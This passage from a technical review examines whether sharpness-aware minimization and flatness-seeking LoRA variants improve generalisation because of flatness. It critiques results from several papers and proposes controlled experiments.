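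For small ρ, the new gradient is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian. The extra term is the gradient of ρ‖g‖, so SAM behaves like ordinary training with a penalty on the length of the gradient.

In this network, ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps never changes θ₁² − θ₂², while SAM shrinks it towards zero. SAM therefore pulls the weights towards (1, 1), one of the flattest solutions. But every solution computes the same function, so SAM lowers the sharpness without improving the test error.

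### What an experiment has to show

Several papers treat better accuracy as evidence about sharpness. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites SAM's gains as part of its evidence that sharpness and test error are strongly correlated. Deng and colleagues reason the same way about LoRA, and *5% > 100%* cites them as having verified the connection between sharpness and generalisation.

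To support that conclusion, an experiment needs to show three things:

- The finished models are flatter, by a measure that rescaling the weights or raising the model's confidence can't lower.
- They do better on held-out data than models from equally well-tuned ordinary training.
- The improvement comes from the lower sharpness and not from some other effect of the method.

The last of these is the hardest to show. One approach is to lower sharpness in several ways and check whether held-out results improve each time. In Kaur and colleagues' large-batch runs, SAM lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue without improving accuracy, so that measure failed a simple version of this test.

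### Flatness-seeking LoRA

Deng and colleagues use LoRA's gradients to estimate the perturbation that SAM would apply to the merged weights, then apply an equivalent change to one of the two LoRA matrices. They call this Flat-LoRA, but it differs from the 2024 method of the same name. Like SAM, their method needs two gradients per update. Their variant, EFlat-LoRA, needs only one because it reuses a running average of earlier perturbations.

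| Model and task | LoRA | Flat-LoRA | EFlat-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, six tasks with few training examples | 80.0 | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, eight language-understanding tasks | 88.4 | Not given | 89.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium, turning data into text (BLEU score) | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
| GPT-2 Large, same task | 69.9 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, science questions | 90.1 | Not given | 91.6 |
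| Qwen-VL-Chat, questions about photographs | 50.7 | Not given | 51.7 |

The gains are interesting, but less consistent than they appear in the table. The LoRA scores for RoBERTa come from an earlier paper, so the runs may differ in more than the method. On the eight-task benchmark, two tasks account for about 70% of the average gain. The Qwen-VL-Chat results use the best of four radii for each task, and five of the eight runs scored slightly below plain LoRA. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with 16 images per class, EFlat-LoRA did worse than LoRA on three of five datasets.

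The paper's main results don't include sharpness measurements for any of these models, before or after training. The theory doesn't make up for the missing measurements. Deng and colleagues say that the difference between the sharpness found with EFlat-LoRA's perturbation and with SAM's shrinks during training, but the bound they prove on this difference approaches a positive constant rather than zero.

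The GPT-2 Medium results also fit the flatness explanation poorly. Flat-LoRA, which follows SAM more closely, scored the same as plain LoRA, while the rougher approximation of SAM scored half a point higher. RoBERTa showed the opposite pattern when trained on few examples.

### Controls for other effects of the method

*Bi-LoRA* has better controls. It trains two LoRA additions at once, one to lower the loss and the other, which is limited in size, to raise it, then discards the second. This avoids SAM's second gradient computation, so an update takes 9% longer than with plain LoRA. Applying SAM directly to the LoRA matrices more than doubles the time. The paper also tests adding random noise during training, either to all the weights or to the model's output scores. The last two columns are averages over four benchmarks.

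| Method | Llama 2-7B, maths | Llama 2-7B, code | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 58.2 | 24.8 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| Noise on outputs | 59.2 | 25.4 | 49.8 | 65.3 |
| Noise on weights | 59.4 | 26.3 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| SAM on LoRA matrices | 59.2 | 26.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Bi-LoRA | 60.3 | 27.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |

Bi-LoRA has the highest score in every column. To check whether the gain came from having a second addition, the researchers trained both additions to lower the loss. The Llama 3.1 average was then 49.9, almost the same as with plain LoRA, so the gain depends on training one addition to raise the loss.

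Raising the loss during training could still help in ways unrelated to flatness. Adding noise to the outputs doesn't perturb the weights, yet it matched SAM on maths and produced over half of SAM's gain on Qwen. But it produced almost none of the gain on Llama 3.1, and with three runs per method, many of these differences are within the variation between runs.

The paper's only evidence about sharpness is its plots for T5-base, a much smaller model. Over the merged weights, Bi-LoRA was flattest, followed by SAM on the LoRA matrices and then plain LoRA, which matches their accuracy ranking in the table. This is encouraging, but it compares only three methods, and the paper doesn't report sharpness for the models with the largest accuracy gains.

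### Becoming flatter through overconfidence

In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) measured both sharpness and held-out loss, though in pre-training rather than fine-tuning. They found that SAM usually made language models worse, and traced this to how it lowered their sharpness.

The Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first depends on how curved the loss is as a function of the model's output scores, and the second on how curved those scores are as functions of the weights. The first part shrinks as the model becomes more confident, as in the earlier example of enlarged logits, even when its predictions are wrong.

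In image models, the two parts contributed about equally to the direction in which SAM's penalty pushes the weights. In language models, the part that rewards confidence dominated. Singh and colleagues therefore designed Functional-SAM, which ignores the perturbation's effect on that part. They also tried "preconditioning", which scales the perturbation to each weight in the same way as the Adam optimiser scales its steps. These are the results for a model with 24 million parameters:

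| Method | Held-out loss | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue by 74% but increased the held-out loss. Functional-SAM reduced the eigenvalue by only 42% and had the lowest loss. The differences in loss are small but far larger than the variation between seeds, which Singh and colleagues report is around the fourth decimal place. At 1.2 billion parameters, preconditioned Functional-SAM was still slightly better than AdamW, with a loss of 2.61 against 2.63.

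They think flatness helps, provided the model doesn't achieve it through overconfidence. The trace fits this view better than the largest eigenvalue does, since the model with the lowest trace also has the lowest loss. But SAM and preconditioned SAM have similar traces and differ in loss by 0.05, almost as much as the best method gains over AdamW, so something other than the trace must also affect the loss.

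These runs also never repeated a batch of training text, so there was almost no generalisation gap to reduce. The lower held-out loss probably reflects better optimisation. In fine-tuning, where a model often sees a small dataset several times, a smaller generalisation gap could account for more of the improvement.

### Equally flat solutions that generalise or memorise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied a problem simple enough that they could calculate the lowest possible sharpness. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

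Small changes to the architecture gave three different outcomes:

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the first layer | No | No |
| Biases and a simplified LayerNorm | No | Yes |

The network with biases shows how a flat solution can fail. Suppose only one neuron is active on each example, with activation h and output weight a, so that ah must equal 1 or −1. Apart from a constant, each example contributes a²‖x‖² + h² to the trace, where x is the input with an extra 1 for the bias. This sum is smallest when h² = ‖x‖, and Wen and colleagues prove that no solution that fits the data has a smaller trace than one that meets this condition on every example.

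Two very different networks reach this minimum, both with a trace of about 22.3. One has a neuron for each of the four combinations of the first two inputs and gets every possible example right. The other has a separate neuron for each of the 100 training examples and outputs zero for any other input. When trained with SAM, the network with biases became flatter than one trained by gradient descent with weight decay, but generalised much worse.

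Measuring worst-case sharpness instead doesn't solve the problem, because it would favour the network that memorises. That network's curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, so its largest eigenvalue is about 0.22. In the network that generalises, about 25 examples share each neuron, which concentrates the curvature and gives a largest eigenvalue of about 3.

With the simplified LayerNorm, there are also flattest solutions that generalise and flattest solutions that don't, but SAM found one that does. Sharpness can't explain this, because the solutions are equally flat, so SAM must have some other tendency that helped. Wen and colleagues don't identify it.

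Wen and colleagues conclude that no theory based on sharpness alone can explain generalisation in all neural networks. A single counterexample is enough to support this, even though these networks are tiny, the data are artificial and, as Wen and colleagues accept, the results cover few architectures. Defenders of flatness can still point out that it is sufficient for good generalisation when there are no biases.

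### Regularised models that end up sharper

The first requirement, that SAM produces flatter models, can also fail. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without common regularisers, using ten matched seeds per setting. The table gives two of their sharpness measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, which comes from Petzka and colleagues. For both, higher values mean sharper models.

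| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 0.023 | 22 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.25 | 93% | 83.5% | 8.7 | 4,876 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 65% | 62.9% | 14.8 | 4,156 |
| Augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 98% | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

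Except at the smallest radius, SAM made the models sharper by these measures, and usually more accurate. Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to tell apart two circles of points. Networks trained on circles that were closer together were sharper, even though every network classified the test points perfectly.

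They explain the SAM results by suggesting that SAM makes the model robust to certain nearby changes in the weights, and that this needn't lower broader measures of sharpness. This is plausible, and none of their measures is the largest rise in loss within distance ρ of the current weights, which is what SAM targets.

Differences in training loss could also explain much of the pattern. Both measures in the table shrink towards zero as a classifier becomes more confident in predictions that are already correct. The baseline had a training loss of about 0.0001. At ρ = 0.25 the network no longer fitted all its training images, and its Fisher–Rao norm was about 80 times higher than at ρ = 0.05. Comparing the networks at equal training loss would show how much of the extra sharpness remains.

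One experiment is closer to fine-tuning because it trained a pre-trained ResNet-18 on a dataset with 200 classes. SAM raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%, and the Fisher–Rao norm fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.43. The finding that SAM sharpens models may therefore not carry over to fine-tuned ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues say the causal relationship remains unresolved.

### Measuring how unevenly curvature is spread

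*Rényi Sharpness*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, argues that the problem lies in the usual measures. It divides each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and defines sharpness as

−(1/(1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α,

where α is a positive number other than 1. With α = 0.5, four equal curvatures give −1.39, while curvatures of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.50, so the uneven set counts as sharper. Multiplying every curvature by 100 changes nothing. This removes the effect of rescaling a layer, but the result no longer measures how much the loss rises.

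For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Kendall's τ with the generalisation gap was between 0.59 and 0.78 for the new measure on individual layers, and −0.05 for the ordinary trace. However, the researchers tried several values of α and reported the one with the highest correlation. Their rule for choosing α from the shape of the spectrum matched the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. Testing the measure on new models with α fixed by this rule would be more convincing.

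Wen's memorising network shows that an even spectrum does not ensure good generalisation. Its 100 non-zero eigenvalues are all equal, and no network that fits 100 examples exactly can have a more even spectrum under squared loss. Evenness may still correlate with generalisation among the networks that training usually finds.

The researchers also turned their measure into a training method, RSAM. When they fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 88.3% with ordinary training, 89.4% with SAM and 89.6% with RSAM. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 98.1%, 98.5% and 98.6%. SAM therefore achieved most of RSAM's gain over ordinary training.

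RSAM provides only weak support for the new measure because it replaces the Hessian with squared gradients to save computation. Its perturbation then points along the gradient, as in SAM. If α is above 1, RSAM is SAM with a radius that varies during training, and if α is below 1, the perturbation moves down the gradient instead of up. The small improvement over SAM could come from a better choice of radius, although the researchers expect larger gains from the exact measure.

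### From a successful intervention to a prediction

When two runs share their data, seed and settings and only one uses SAM, a repeatable difference in test error is an effect of SAM. A correlation across a pool of models can't establish such an effect. However, the comparison doesn't show that flatness caused the difference, because SAM also changes the model's confidence, how closely it fits the training data and possibly which features it learns.

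Sharpness could affect generalisation and still be a poor predictor of it. Andriushchenko and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two, but they accept that reducing sharpness during training can improve generalisation. Suppose differences in sharpness cause test error to vary across a pool of models with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and unrelated causes add variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. If both are normally distributed, τ between sharpness and test error is only about 0.16, and the flatter model has the lower error in 58% of pairs. Measuring sharpness would then be little help in choosing between two finished models, although lowering it during training would reduce error on average.

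A better experiment would fine-tune one language model on the same data with SAM, Functional-SAM, weight noise and output noise, each at several strengths. The researchers would then measure sharpness at equal training loss, correcting for rescaling and confidence. If held-out error had the same relationship to sharpness under every method, that would be good evidence that sharpness itself matters. If the relationship differed between methods, their other effects would more likely explain the changes in error.
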